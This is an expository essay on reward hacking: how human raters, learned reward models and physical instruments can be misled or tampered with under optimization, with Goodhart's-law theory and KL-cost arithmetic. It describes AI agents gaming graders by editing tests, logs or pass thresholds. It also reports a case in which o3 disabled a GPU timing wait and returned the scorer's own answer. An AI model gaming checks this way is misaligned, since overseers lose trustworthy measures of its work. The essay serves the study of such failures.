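# How hard human raters and learned reward models are to corrupt, compared with physical measurement

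## Graders, and two ways to get a score that was not earned

Developers train an AI system by giving its outputs or their consequences a numerical score and making high-scoring behaviour more likely. The grader is whatever produces the score, which can be an instrument, a program, a person or another neural network. The optimizer is whatever searches for high scores, which can be a model in training, a routine that keeps the best of several samples, or an agent that pursues a score while it works.

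An optimizer responds only to the score, so it favours an output that scores well without the quality the score is meant to measure just as it favours good work. Researchers call this reward hacking. Much of modern AI training relies on opinions, either human ratings or the output of networks that predict human ratings, although most people would sooner trust a physical measurement, such as a load or an elapsed time, than somebody's opinion of a written report. As optimizers get better at searching, it matters more whether these graders are easier to corrupt than an instrument, and by how much.

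### From human comparisons to a trained model

In simple cases a designer can write the grader as a rule. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of a thermostat that learns by trial and error, earning one point whenever the room is within two degrees of 70°F and nothing otherwise. No one can write a comparable rule for another of his examples, a good short poem about an optimistic goldfish, or for most of what people ask of a chatbot. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) grew out of this difficulty. It replaces the written rule with a model of what people prefer.

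The procedure starts from a language model that already follows instructions. People then compare two answers to a prompt and mark the one they prefer. Some projects collect finer judgements, such as an eight-point scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better", but they commonly reduce these to a win or loss before training. Comparison suits human raters because telling a good answer from a bad one is easier than writing a good one. It also introduces error from the start because, as Lambert points out, both answers may be wrong and the winner merely less so.

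Next, developers fit a learned reward model to these comparisons. This is usually a copy of the language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number for a prompt and answer together. The fitting rests on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for the outcome of pairwise contests. If the reward model gives answers A and B the scores r(A) and r(B), the formula puts the probability that a person prefers A at

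P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the difference is 1, and the formula gives A a 73% chance of being chosen. The training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the rater's actual choice, so it is 0.31 if the rater chose A and 1.31 if the rater chose B. Training adjusts the network to reduce the average loss over tens of thousands of such pairs. OpenAI's InstructGPT of 2022, which became the template for the field, used 33,000 prompts at this stage. Only the difference between scores enters the formula, so adding 10 to both leaves the 73% unchanged. A reward model's score therefore has no zero or unit of its own, unlike a reading in newtons, and is informative only when compared with other scores from the same model.

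In the last step the reward model takes the place of the human raters. The language model, which in this role goes by the name of policy, generates answers to a fresh set of prompts. The reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts the policy's parameters towards answers that score higher. The quantity that the algorithm maximizes has two parts:

average reward − β × KL(policy ‖ starting model).

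The KL divergence measures how far the policy's outputs have moved from those of the model it started from. It is the average, over the policy's own outputs, of the natural logarithm of the factor by which each output's probability has changed. It is measured in nats and is zero when nothing has changed. A larger β keeps the policy closer to its starting point, which leaves the optimizer less room to increase the reward.

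Lambert derives the policy that would maximize this objective exactly. It multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(reward/β), then rescales the results so that they sum to one. If two answers are equally good but the reward model overrates one by two points, training multiplies the overrated answer's odds against the other by about 7.4 when β is 1, and by about 55 when β is 0.5. The penalty limits how far the policy moves, but it works the same way whether or not the points were earned.

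An optimizer can also exploit a grader without training the model. In best-of-n sampling, which *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* (2026) describes for the case of an imperfect reward model, a system draws n answers to the same prompt and returns the one with the highest score. The model's parameters don't change, but the distribution of answers users receive does, so the KL divergence applies here too. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, cites an upper bound of ln n − (n − 1)/n on this divergence, which is 1.8 nats for the best of 16 answers and 7.3 for the best of 4,096.

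For some tasks, developers don't need a preference model. A program can compare the final answer to a mathematics problem with the known result, or run code against unit tests. Training on such automatic checkers is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The term dates from the Tülu 3 project of 2024 and became widely known through DeepSeek R1. R1's final training stage used checkers for reasoning problems and preference-based reward models for general requests, so several graders may well score the same model.

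### Four graders for one bridge

Suppose an AI system designs footbridges, and its developers want bridges that will carry a stated load for decades. To grade a design, they could build the bridge and test it under ballast, run a simulation script on the design file, have an engineer rate a report the system writes about the design, or have a learned reward model score the same report.

| Grader | Chain from outcome to score | Where the output can mislead it | Where an optimizer could tamper |
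|---|---|---|---|
| Load test | Built bridge, ballast on the deck, bending of the steel, strain gauge, logged reading | In the bridge itself: strong at the tested points and for the tested hours, weak elsewhere | Gauge calibration, amount of ballast, the log |
| Simulation script | Design file, the script's model of materials and loads, computed stress, pass or fail | Load cases that the script leaves out, shapes that its numerical model handles badly | The script, its material tables, the pass threshold, the results file |
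| Engineer | Design, report, the engineer's picture of the bridge, rating, record | Omissions and false figures in the report, confident prose, the reader's haste | Bribery or threats, the delivery of the report, the record of the rating |
| Learned reward model | Design, report, the network's internal state, one number | As with the engineer, and also through wording that raises the score for no reason a person would recognize | The comparisons used in fitting, the network's parameters, the code that passes the score on |

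Misleading a grader means raising the score through the output while the grader still works as designed. Tampering means raising the score by changing the grader or the channel that carries its data. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, illustrate the difference with schools. A teacher who alters the marks sets the metric directly, without changing what the pupils have learned. A teacher who drills general test-taking skill raises marks without changing the exam, but marks on that test are then a less reliable guide to how the pupils would do on another.

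*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), draws a similar distinction. A model can pad an answer, flatter the user, invent plausible reasoning or play to a judge's blind spots, all through what it writes. It can also bypass the task by rewriting tests, exploiting logs or altering observation channels, which the survey associates mainly with agents that write code, use tools or control a body. Such agents have access that a plain text generator lacks. If an agent can write to the folder that holds the simulation script, it can raise the permitted stress by editing one line.

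Every grader in the table produces a record, so an agent that can alter the record can change its score whatever the kind of grader. An agent that can edit the log of a load test needs neither a good bridge nor a persuasive report, and the physics of the test gives no protection against the edit. Protection has to come from permissions and custody, which can be tight or slack around any kind of grader. For answer keys, Wahi notes that an agent that cannot inspect the stored labels cannot cheat by copying them. The kind of grader matters most for misleading, where the optimizer can influence the score only through its output.

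The boundary is sometimes unclear. A bribe offered in the report's covering letter is part of the output, but it works by changing the engineer's motives. A passage that an AI judge treats as an instruction, instead of as material to assess, is a similar case. Both act on the grader through the material it is supposed to read, and a defender has to guard against them as tampering even though no one has broken into anything.

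### What makes a grader represented

In the load test, force passes through the steel and deforms the gauge along with it, so the score comes from the event the developers care about, or at least from a sample of it. The engineer with the report rates a mental picture of the bridge, formed from a document the optimizer wrote. A represented grader scores its own picture of the outcome in this way. It gives the same score to any two bridges that produce the same picture, whatever happens when people walk on them. Wang and colleagues describe the same problem in mathematics, where a flawed grader may give a valid proof and a fabricated argument identical marks.

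A learned reward model relies on representations twice. It scores an encoding of the report, and it learned to score from earlier ratings by people who were working from pictures. The simulation script falls between a reward model and a physical measurement. It also scores a model of the bridge, but it computes that model from the design file by fixed rules that anyone can inspect, and fluent prose has no effect on it. If the task were to write software instead, unit tests would run the software itself and come close to measuring the few behaviours they exercise.

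An instrument's reading is still not the same as the quality that people want. An afternoon's test of the footbridge covers very little of the decades of use it is meant for. Instruments can also be wrong outside their range, as with Manheim and Garrabrant's example of a wind gauge that reads too low in winds faster than it was designed for. A grader that relies on a representation of the outcome can still be reliable. Wahi observes that a single number can preserve the whole ordering that a particular task requires, and when it does, a higher score still means a better output. Problems arise only when the representation differs from the outcome in some cases and an optimizer can reach those cases.

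### Goodhart's law, and which errors an optimizer can use

Goodhart's law holds that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" for purposes of control. The economist Charles Goodhart formulated it in 1975 in a discussion of British monetary policy. The popular version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

Goodhart's law is too blunt a guide for choosing graders, because some errors persist under optimization pressure much more than others. Suppose that the true strength of candidate bridges varies normally, that a strain gauge adds random error with the same spread, and that a designer picks a bridge whose reading is two units above the average. Its true strength will be, on average, only one unit above, because half the apparent advantage was luck. Manheim and Garrabrant call this the regressional form of Goodhart's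 law, and it affects every inexact metric. The chosen bridge is still better than the average one, though, and repeated measurements reduce the error. If the designer averages sixteen independent readings, a result two units above the mean corresponds to a true strength about 1.9 units above it.

Scoring an output repeatedly does not remove an error that depends on the output itself. A reward model that overrates a certain report will give it the same wrong score on the sixteenth reading as on the first. But an optimizer can't necessarily exploit such an error. If a grader adds five points to every output, comparisons between outputs don't change, and Wahi uses that case to show that a badly calibrated score can be quite safe to optimize. Errors are harmful when they are larger for some outputs than for others and affect outputs that the search can reach.

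Wahi works through a small invented example, using exact arithmetic and no experiment on a real model. A system can produce five outputs. The best has a true value of 0.9, and the grader scores it at 0.8. The grader's worst error is on an output that appears once in 200 draws, which has a true value of 0.1 but gets a perfect score of 1. On ordinary samples the grader looks accurate, with an average score of 0.30 against an average true value of 0.31. Best-of-n sampling improves the output at first, and at n = 8 the average score is 0.78 and the average true value is 0.68. At n = 100 the score has risen to 0.95, but the true value has fallen to 0.29, below where it began. At n = 1,000 the system returns the rare, overrated output 99 times in 100.

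Someone who checked that grader on a few dozen typical outputs would probably have missed the flaw, which was too rare to show in the average but common enough for a search to find. A KL penalty would help here because the bad output is far from the system's usual behaviour. It helps much less in Wahi's companion case, where the grader overrates the output the system already produces half the time. In that case, the true value falls as soon as selection begins.

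Noise limits how much a score can reveal, but it gives an optimizer nothing to exploit. An optimizer can exploit errors that recur with particular outputs, and every grader in the table makes some. Some of these errors may be harder to exploit than others. A weak bridge that reads strong on the gauge still has to hold up real ballast during the test, and each added tonne puts more load on the steel. In a report, "fifty tonnes" takes no more effort to write than "five tonnes", although a careful engineer may ask for the calculations behind it. Does the effort needed to get a false score grow without limit as the score rises, or is some fixed amount enough to get any score at all?

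## How to define the cost of corrupting a grader, and when it is bounded

A designer has to compare two costs, because earned scores get harder to obtain as they rise, just as false ones may. The corruption cost C(s) is the minimum resources an optimizer needs to get a score s without the quality that the score should indicate. The honest cost H(s) is the minimum it needs to get the same score by having that quality. An optimizer that responds only to the score uses whichever method takes fewer resources, so it corrupts the grader wherever C(s) is below H(s). The corruption cost is bounded if some fixed amount of resources is enough to get every false score, and unbounded otherwise.

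There is no established theory called corruption cost. The definitions combine ideas from research on Goodhart's law, corrupted reward channels (which Everitt and others formalized in 2017) and costly signalling in economics. The cost curves below, and the calculations in nats for particular kinds of grader, are original derivations from textbook formulas. The general theorems come from the papers cited beside them.

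### Three cost curves

Suppose the honest cost of a score s is H(s) = s², so each further point costs more than the one before. The table compares this honest cost with the costs of corrupting three imaginary graders.

| Score s | Honest cost, s² | Corruption cost with a flat price of 100 | Corruption cost of 10s | Corruption cost of 2s² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25 | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| 10 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 200 |
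| 20 | 400 | 100 | 200 | 800 |

The grader with a flat corruption cost of 100 fails above a score of 10, where honest work costs more than that. A cap on the corruption cost does no harm if the honest cost stays below it. If the best possible work costs 60, an optimizer has no reason to spend 100 on a forgery. The grader with a corruption cost of 10s has no cap, but it also fails above a score of 10, where the honest cost, s², exceeds 10s. Only the grader with a corruption cost of 2s² holds at every score. Whether or not the corruption cost is capped, a grader holds only if that cost stays above the honest cost at every score that honest work can reach.

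If a task is impossible, the honest cost is infinite, so any finite corruption cost is lower. For example, if developers ask for a footbridge lighter than any known material allows, every design that passes is a false pass, no matter which grader is used.

So far the optimizer has either earned its whole score or faked all of it, but many real outputs do some of each, such as a sound report that exaggerates its results. Suppose the score is the sum of earned and false points. If each false point costs 10, the optimizer earns the first 5 points, because each of those costs less than 10 to earn, and fakes the rest. True quality stops rising at 5, whereas it would rise to 10 if the optimizer had to earn or fake the whole score. If s false points instead cost 2s², the lowest-cost mixture earns two-thirds of any score and fakes one-third. A score of 12 then costs 64 for 8 earned points and 32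 for 4 false ones, compared with 144 for honest work alone. The grader overstates quality by half at every level, but a higher score still means better work.

### Almost every imperfect grader is hackable

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) shows that a designer can rarely avoid the comparison by finding a grader that nothing can corrupt. The paper calls a reward function unhackable, with respect to the true reward, if no change of policy that raises the expected score lowers the expected true reward. In one example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and its owner values each clean room equally. A reward function that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning both of the other rooms. One that counts the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, as long as the robot either cleans a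 room or leaves it.

That second result fails if the robot can act at random. Cleaning the attic 60% of the time, and nothing else, earns an expected score of 0.6 and is worth 0.6 to the owner. Cleaning the attic half the time and the kitchen every time earns only 0.5 but is worth 1.5. Skalse and colleagues prove in general that, among all policies that may randomize, an unhackable reward function must either rank every policy exactly as the true reward does or give them all the same score. This remains true if we consider only policies that already score close to the maximum, or only policies that randomize very little. An imperfect but unhackable reward function always exists if the candidate policies form a finite list, but training a neural network searches a continuum of policies.

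The theorem shows that a corrupting change of policy exists, but not how hard it would be to find. Skalse and colleagues describe their definition as arguably too strict, partly because it also counts policies with a low score and a high true value. An optimizer is unlikely to come across such policies; their example is that a robot learning to wash dishes won't solve climate change along the way. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) sets out a weaker definition by Laidlaw and others. This definition covers only reward functions that correlate with the true reward under a reference policy, and counts one as hackable if the policy that maximizes it earns less true reward than the reference policy.

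In practice, optimization often doesn't exploit the flaw in a hackable reward function. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, generated small artificial environments, such as grids with a goal in one corner, and paired randomly drawn true rewards with imperfect versions of them. In 19.3% of their runs, the true reward rose and then fell as optimization of the imperfect reward increased. The percentage depends on how they drew the environments and is weak evidence about chatbots, but it does show that a hackable reward function can go unhacked. The strict definition counts both a load test on a footbridge and an engineer's opinion of a report as hackable, so telling them apart requires a measure of how hard each is to corrupt.

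### What an informative signal has to cost

Economists have long studied what false signals cost. In Michael Spence's 1973 model of hiring, an employer can't see how productive applicants are but can see their education, which in the model adds nothing to their productivity. Suppose some workers produce 2 and others 1, and a unit of education costs the less productive workers 1 and the more productive ones ½. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least y units and 1 to everyone else, so meeting the requirement raises a worker's wage by 1. It costs a less productive worker y, which isn't worthwhile if y is above 1, and a more productive worker y/2, which is worthwhile if y is below 2. Any requirement between 1 and 2 therefore separates the two groups.

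The signal is informative because a false one costs more than it brings in, while a true one costs less. This condition can hold even when the cost of a false signal is bounded. That cost has to exceed 1 here because the wage gain is 1; if the gain were 3, the education requirement would have to lie between 3 and 6. If education cost both groups the same, no requirement would separate them. Applying the condition to graders adds a third quantity to C and H, the value of the score to whoever seeks it. A worker can opt out if neither route is worthwhile, but a training process can't unless the developers penalize how far it moves the model.

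Strategic classification applies similar reasoning to decisions made by algorithms. *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (Shrivastava, Manwani and colleagues, 2026) credits Hardt and others (2016) with the field's standard form, a game in which a designer publishes a rule and applicants then alter their features at a cost. For rules that add up weighted features, the paper gives the applicants' exact best response. Applicants who change anything change only the feature that raises the score most per unit of cost, and no applicant incurs a cost greater than the value of acceptance.

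Say a loan is worth 10 to each applicant and the cheapest way to raise a credit score yields half a point per unit spent. No one will then raise a score by more than 5 points. A lender who wants to accept applicants with an original score of at least 60 can set the bar at 65, because exactly those applicants can reach it without spending more than the loan is worth. The lender accepts the same people as it would without manipulation, but applicants who started between 60 and 65 have to pay for points they should not have needed.

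The correction works even though applicants can easily gain false points, but only if the lender knows how many they can gain per unit and that rate is the same for everyone. An applicant who found a trick worth two points per unit could raise a score of 45 by 20 points and pass. Developers who train a model on a grader are in a worse position than the lender, because they seldom know the most efficient trick in advance, and the optimizer may find new ones as it searches.

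Shrivastava and colleagues also allow for real improvement, since a course taken to impress an admissions office may teach the applicant something. In their one-feature case, the best threshold therefore lies between the ordinary one and the fully raised one. They assume that an applicant who acquires a feature becomes as likely to succeed as those who already had it. This is plausible for vocational training, but Goodhart's law is a reason to doubt it.

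### Paying in nats

For a language model in training, a natural measure of cost is KL divergence from the starting model, which the usual RLHF objective already penalizes at β per nat. The less often the starting model produces an output, the higher that output's cost. KL divergence does not measure computing time, and gradient-based training may reach an output that would take billions of random samples to find.

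The calculation is simplest for a grader that only passes or fails an output, such as a set of unit tests. Let q be the probability that the starting model produces a good output that passes, and p the probability that it produces a bad output that passes. Suppose the optimizer shifts the model until it produces only outputs that pass, and otherwise leaves their relative frequencies alone. The probability of every passing output rises by the same factor, 1/(p + q), so

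KL cost = ln(1/(p + q)), and honest share of passes = q/(p + q).

A careful checker might pass a bad output once in a million draws, so p = 10⁻⁶. On a task where the chance of an honest pass is q = 10⁻³ per draw, reaching a pass takes 6.9 nats and 99.9% of passes are honest. On a much harder task, where q = 10⁻⁸, it takes 13.8 nats and only 1% are honest. The corruption cost, C = ln(1/p), is the cost of producing only false passes. It is 13.8 nats on both tasks because the checker is the same. The honest cost, H = ln(1/q), rises from 6.9 to 18.4 nats. The odds that a pass is honest are q/p = e^(C − H), so each additional nat of C − H multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

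If a pass/fail grader ever passes a bad output, its corruption cost is always bounded, because no score is higher than a pass. The bound can be high enough for every task the developers set. It can also become too low without warning when they move on to harder tasks, because an error rate of one in a million looks excellent in any ordinary test of the grader.

Graders that give numerical scores need a different calculation. We write the score as quality plus error, where the error recurs whenever the grader scores the same output. For now, we assume that error is independent of quality among the starting model's outputs, so knowing how good an output is doesn't help predict how far the grader misjudges it. We then need to find the least KL divergence that raises the mean error by g.

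Let Q be the distribution of error under the starting model and P any distribution with a mean that is higher by g. A standard inequality in information theory holds for every number λ:

KL(P ‖ Q) ≥ λ × (mean of X under P) − ln(mean of e^(λX) under Q).

If the error X is Gaussian with mean zero and standard deviation σ, the last term is λ²σ²/2. The right-hand side is then λg − λ²σ²/2, which reaches its maximum of g²/(2σ²) at λ = g/σ². Shifting the distribution up by g has exactly this cost, so no method has a lower one. With σ = 1, the cost is 0.5 nats for a false gain of 1, 8 nats for a gain of 4, and 50 nats for a gain of 10.

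The same formula gives the honest cost when quality is Gaussian. If quality has twice the variance of error, corruption costs twice as much as honest work at every score, as with the grader whose corruption cost is 2s². The optimizer's lowest-cost mixture is again two-thirds earned and one-third false. When the variances are equal, the mixture is half and half, as in the earlier example of a noisy strain gauge. In RLHF with a penalty of β, mean quality and mean error each rise by their own variance divided by β. Halving β doubles both increases, so stronger optimization produces more real quality and more false score.

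Error with an exponential tail is easier to exploit than Gaussian error. If the error has a mean and standard deviation of 1, raising its mean by 10 takes 7.6 nats instead of 50, and each further point takes a little under one nat. The corruption cost is unbounded but grows in proportion to the false gain, as it does at 10 per point in the table. If quality is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1, each further point of it takes more nats than the last, so the optimizer stops adding to it, and mean quality never rises by more than 1, however high the score goes.

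Power-law tails remove the cost almost entirely. Suppose the probability that error exceeds t is t⁻³ for every t above 1, which makes the average error 1.5. Let the optimizer leave the model as it is except for a fraction α of the time, when it draws from outputs with an error above t. Two bounds follow:

gain in mean error ≥ α(t − 1.5), and KL cost ≤ α × 3 ln t.

The cost bound holds because restricting the model to outputs with error above t would cost ln(t³) = 3 ln t nats, and using such outputs only a fraction α of the time costs at most α times as much. To raise mean error by 10, set α = 10/(t − 1.5). With t = 1,000, about one output in a hundred is corrupt and the cost is at most 0.21 nats. With t = 1,000,000, the figures fall to about one in a hundred thousand and at most 0.0004 nats. If the error were Gaussian with the same variance, the same increase would cost 67 nats. The error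 added by each corrupt output grows in proportion to t, but the cost of using only such outputs grows with ln t, so raising t can bring the total cost as close to zero as one likes. Average quality doesn't change, because the corrupt outputs are chosen only by their error, which is independent of quality.

### Theorems about the tails of error

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves the general version. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than every exponential. For any heavy-tailed reward with a finite mean, some policy has an arbitrarily high average reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the starting model. The proof shifts a little probability onto outputs with extreme rewards, much as in the power-law calculation. If true quality is light-tailed, a policy this close to the starting model can't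 be much better than it, so a KL penalty can allow a huge reward with almost no improvement.

These policies with almost no KL divergence are not the only ones that score highly, and Kwa and colleagues say that which policy training finds depends on its dynamics. They are more pessimistic about methods that hold KL divergence at a fixed target. Within that limit, an optimizer can trade off how good its ordinary answers are, how often it exploits the grader and how extreme the exploits are. Once the average score is high, they argue, its best option is to let ordinary quality fall and make the exploits more extreme.

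For light-tailed error, Kwa and colleagues prove the opposite. If error is independent of quality and quality has no upper limit, average quality grows without limit as developers relax the penalty. Exponential error is a borderline case. Their definition counts it as light-tailed, but the penalized objective has no maximum once β is small enough, and quality levels off, as calculated above. Their companion theorem on selecting outputs above a threshold excludes this case by requiring a tail thinner than every exponential.

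El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, study selection instead of KL divergence. They keep only the top fraction of candidates by measured score and examine how well the score correlates with the goal within that group. When the goal and the measurement error are both Gaussian, the correlation fades extremely slowly as selection tightens. When the goal has an upper limit and the error is exponential, the correlation drops to zero and the expected goal levels off. If the error instead follows a power law, the expected goal rises at first, then falls back to where it would have been without any selection, and the correlation is negative during the fall. The result depends on how the two tails compare, and if the goal has a sufficiently thicker tail than the error, the score becomes a better measure of the goal as selection tightens.

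For power-law error, El-Mhamdi and Hoang derive a rule of thumb for how selective one can safely be. If a measure correlates with the goal at 0.9, one can safely select no more narrowly than about the top half of candidates. At 0.99 the limit is the top 14%, roughly a best-of-7 choice, and selecting the top 1% requires a correlation of 0.99995. These figures are rough warnings, because the limit depends on how the goal and the error are distributed. In another of their examples, where the goal also follows a power law, the measure becomes harmful only when selection reaches about one candidate in four million. Developers usually judge a reward model by its correlation with the goal on ordinary outputs, but a high correlation there is very weak evidence of what the best of many samples will be like.

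Kwa and colleagues tested whether the errors of real reward models are heavy-tailed, using two open models with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and 16,000 sequences written by a chat model with the larger one. Most of the score distributions looked close to normal, although the larger model's scores on random text were ambiguous. They also ran an automated search for token sequences that the larger model would rate highly. Using the best sequence found for 1% of outputs would have required over 13 nats of KL divergence and raised the average reward by only a few hundredths of a point, far less than simply selecting high-scoring outputs could achieve with the same divergence.

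That is some evidence that the power-law case doesn't describe these models. But the search covered only a tiny part of more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences. The tests also measured the tail of the reward rather than the tail of the error, which nobody can observe without knowing true quality. A model with a limited text length has finitely many outputs, so its errors can't have a truly infinite tail. In practice, it matters whether the largest errors within reach are big enough to make up for how rare they are.

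Developers can also rule out heavy tails by limiting scores to a fixed range, as with a rating from 1 to 10 or the clipped rewards researchers use to train agents on Atari games. Kwa and colleagues illustrate the drawback with an agent that trades stocks. Financial returns are themselves heavy-tailed, so an agent with a clipped reward has no reason to avoid a ruinous loss more than a large one. A limited range also doesn't solve the pass/fail problem, where a false score needs to be only as high as an honest one.

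### When error depends on quality

The weakest point of the reassuring theorems is their assumption that error is independent of quality, which manipulating a judge violates. An experienced engineer who reads ordinary reports about footbridges will usually form a fair opinion of the bridges. When an optimizer has shaped a report to exploit the engineer's habits of thought, the usual link between the engineer's opinion and the bridge's quality may be absent or reversed. The errors are large because the optimizer works to increase them, and the bridge is often poor because the effort went into the report.

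Defenders of the model can answer that it was meant to test whether optimization fails even when error is independent of quality, and that it does fail. Independence also limits the damage, because in the limit quality can at worst fall back to its starting level. The theory's claim that heavy-tailed reward allows policies to score high with little change from the starting policy deserves more confidence than its claim that light-tailed error is safe, because only the second claim assumes independence.

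Kwa and colleagues show that this guarantee can fail when the grader's errors depend on quality. Let quality be Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1. For outputs with quality between −1 and 1, let the grader's error be Gaussian with a standard deviation of 2, and let the grader be exactly right about all the others. Its errors are light-tailed, average zero at every level of quality, and never vary more than in the independent case. Yet selecting for ever higher scores no longer brings unlimited quality. Reaching a score of 10 takes 50 nats of optimization if the output's quality is really 10, but only about 10 nats if the grader overrates an output of quality 1 by 9. Kwa and colleagues give the limit of average quality as 0, whereas a direct calculation puts it at 1, because the best of the mediocre outputs need the least error to reach a high score. In either case quality stops rising.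 Making the grader more accurate on excellent and terrible work has made it worse to optimize, because excellent work no longer gets overestimated and mediocre work still does.

Dependence between the error and the goal can make outcomes worse as well as stop progress. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the expected goal falls without limit as selection tightens, even though the error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of the goal. In their case, the error has a thicker tail for worse outcomes, so the highest scores come from the worst candidates, which the grader occasionally overrates by an enormous amount. A judge would make errors of this kind if they could appraise competent work but a sufficiently elaborate fraud could deceive them completely.

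Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, study two forms of dependence between goal and error. In one, the two are jointly Gaussian. If the goal also has the larger variance, selecting for the measure always improves the goal, whatever the correlation between goal and error. For example, if the goal has variance 2 and the error variance 1, each extra point on the measure raises the goal by an average of two-thirds of a point when they are uncorrelated, 0.63 when their covariance is 0.5, and 0.75 when it is −0.5. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this case benign because the goal keeps rising, even though the measure becomes less informative within the selected group as selection gets stricter.

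Their other case pairs a light-tailed goal with heavy-tailed error, arranged so that large errors occur mainly where the goal is low. Selection now drives the goal down to its minimum, and does so faster when the error has a lighter tail, because a large error is then a surer sign of a very bad outcome. At a threshold ten times the minimum error, the formula gives an expected goal of roughly a hundredth for one tail and a ten-thousandth for a lighter one. This is one worked example, not a general law, and Majka and El-Mhamdi leave open what happens when the goal itself is heavy-tailed. But it does mean that we can't rank graders by safety from the thickness of the error's tail without also knowing which outputs the errors fall on.

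Experiments suggest that a reward model's error does depend on true quality. Kwa and colleagues note that Gao and others saw true quality fall when they optimized strongly against learned reward models. This should not happen if the error is light-tailed and independent of true quality. Kwa and colleagues think the outputs with the largest errors most likely also have features that people dislike, though they allow that the models Gao and others used may have had heavier-tailed error than the open models.

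In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue from such theorems that any trained system departs somewhat from what its developers intended, and that nobody can show the departure is harmless or say in advance where further optimization becomes harmful. They infer that harm is plausibly the default under strong optimization, and that general-purpose AI needs a principled limit on how far developers optimize it. The theorems don't establish that default, because they describe what follows from particular tails and kinds of dependence without showing how common those are. Developers can also sometimes stop before the turning point. Karwowski and colleagues derive a stopping rule that provably avoids the decline in their small environments, provided that one knows a limit on how far the imperfect reward function can diverge from the true one. Nobody has such a limit for an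 engineer reading reports, or for a reward model trained on the engineer's judgments.

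## What makes physical measurement hard to corrupt, and where it fails

Developers seldom know how large a grader's worst errors are, but they often know what it would take to make a physical instrument wrong by a given amount. A weighbridge reads fifty tonnes only if something presses on it with that weight, or if someone has interfered with the sensor, its wiring or its record. Physical instruments are therefore a natural standard for judging human raters and learned reward models. This standard depends on four conditions, and a measurement that fails one of them can be very easy to falsify.

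### Four conditions

1. The outcome causes the reading, through a law that the optimizer cannot change.
2. A large false reading needs a physical cause of similar size.
3. Independent instruments can repeat the measurement.
4. The outcome persists, so that someone can measure it again later.

This list follows from the definition of corruption cost, not from a standard in measurement science. Condition 1 limits what the optimizer can act on. Steel stretches in proportion to the force on it within its working range, and the design of a bridge doesn't change that relation. An optimizer that controls only the design therefore can't change the reading without changing the bridge.

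Under condition 2, no fixed corruption cost is enough to obtain every possible score. Suppose a merchant buys wheat by weight. To add 20 tonnes to the reading, a dishonest seller has to load 20 tonnes of something else, and adding 40 takes twice as much. The corruption cost therefore has no upper limit, but if wheat costs 200 a tonne and gravel costs 10, it is still lower than the honest cost of supplying wheat at every weight.

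Condition 3 is useful because a different kind of instrument can close that gap. Gravel is about twice as dense as wheat, so a merchant who also measures volume will catch a seller who simply replaces wheat with gravel. The seller might then mix gravel with sawdust to match both weight and volume, but a sieve would catch that. Each additional property the merchant measures rules out more loads, until the cheapest load that passes is mostly wheat.

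The gain from adding a second instrument is easy to calculate when each instrument only passes or fails an output. Suppose nearly everything the starting model produces is bad, and each of two instruments passes one bad output in a thousand. If their errors are independent, they both pass only one bad output in a million, and the difficulty of corrupting the measurement rises from 6.9 nats to 13.8. If they always make the same errors, the second instrument adds nothing. Two strain gauges of the same make on the same girder will share many errors, while a strain gauge and a surveyor's level will share fewer.

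Under Condition 4, corrupting the measurement takes continued effort rather than a single act. A builder could easily hide props under a footbridge for an afternoon's test. To pass unannounced tests over the next thirty years, the builder would have to leave the props there the whole time, and the bridge would then really carry its load. But a later measurement makes corruption harder only if it can still change the score. If a training update has already rewarded the design, a failed test the following spring comes too late to influence that update. Similarly, an independent instrument helps only if someone connects it to the score.

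### Only the physical link has this protection

Between an outcome and a score there are several links: the choice of test conditions, the sensor, the software and the record. Corrupting one link is enough, so the corruption cost of the whole chain is that of its cheapest link:

C(s) = the smallest of C₁(s), C₂(s), …, one term for each link.

Suppose that falsifying the weighbridge's record costs 500, while gravel still costs 10 a tonne. Gravel is cheaper below 50 false tonnes. Above 50, falsifying the record is cheaper, and it costs 500 whether the seller adds sixty false tonnes or six thousand. If there is a limit to what it costs to corrupt one link in the measurement chain, the same limit applies to the whole chain. Passwords and seals can raise that limit, but they don't make it grow with the reading.

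Nuclear inspectors have this problem because a radiation detector may spend months at a site whose owner would prefer a different reading. *Inter-detector differential fuzz testing for tamper detection in gamma spectrometers* (Li, Vavrek and Peisert, 2026) develops a check for tampering with the detector. Inspectors vary the settings of an untampered detector at random, record the resulting series of spectra as its signature, and compare it with a later series. The paper extends this comparison to several detector units, which applies condition 3 to the instrument as well as to the material it measures.

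### Clocks and fast programs

A program can corrupt a measurement of its running time by interfering with the timer, even though it can't make a second longer. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes an example. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, asked OpenAI's model o3 to write a fast program for a graphics processor (GPU). A GPU works alongside the main processor, so a fair timer has to wait until the GPU has finished. The program o3 wrote disabled the wait and returned a correct answer that the scoring system had already computed for comparison, so it appeared to run almost infinitely fast.

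The clock was accurate throughout, but the optimizer controlled which interval it measured. Condition 1 failed because work on the GPU no longer determined the reading. Condition 2 also failed, because an enormous false speed-up took no more code than a small one would have. The people METR paid to attempt its tasks occasionally did something similar without writing code, by starting their clocks late.

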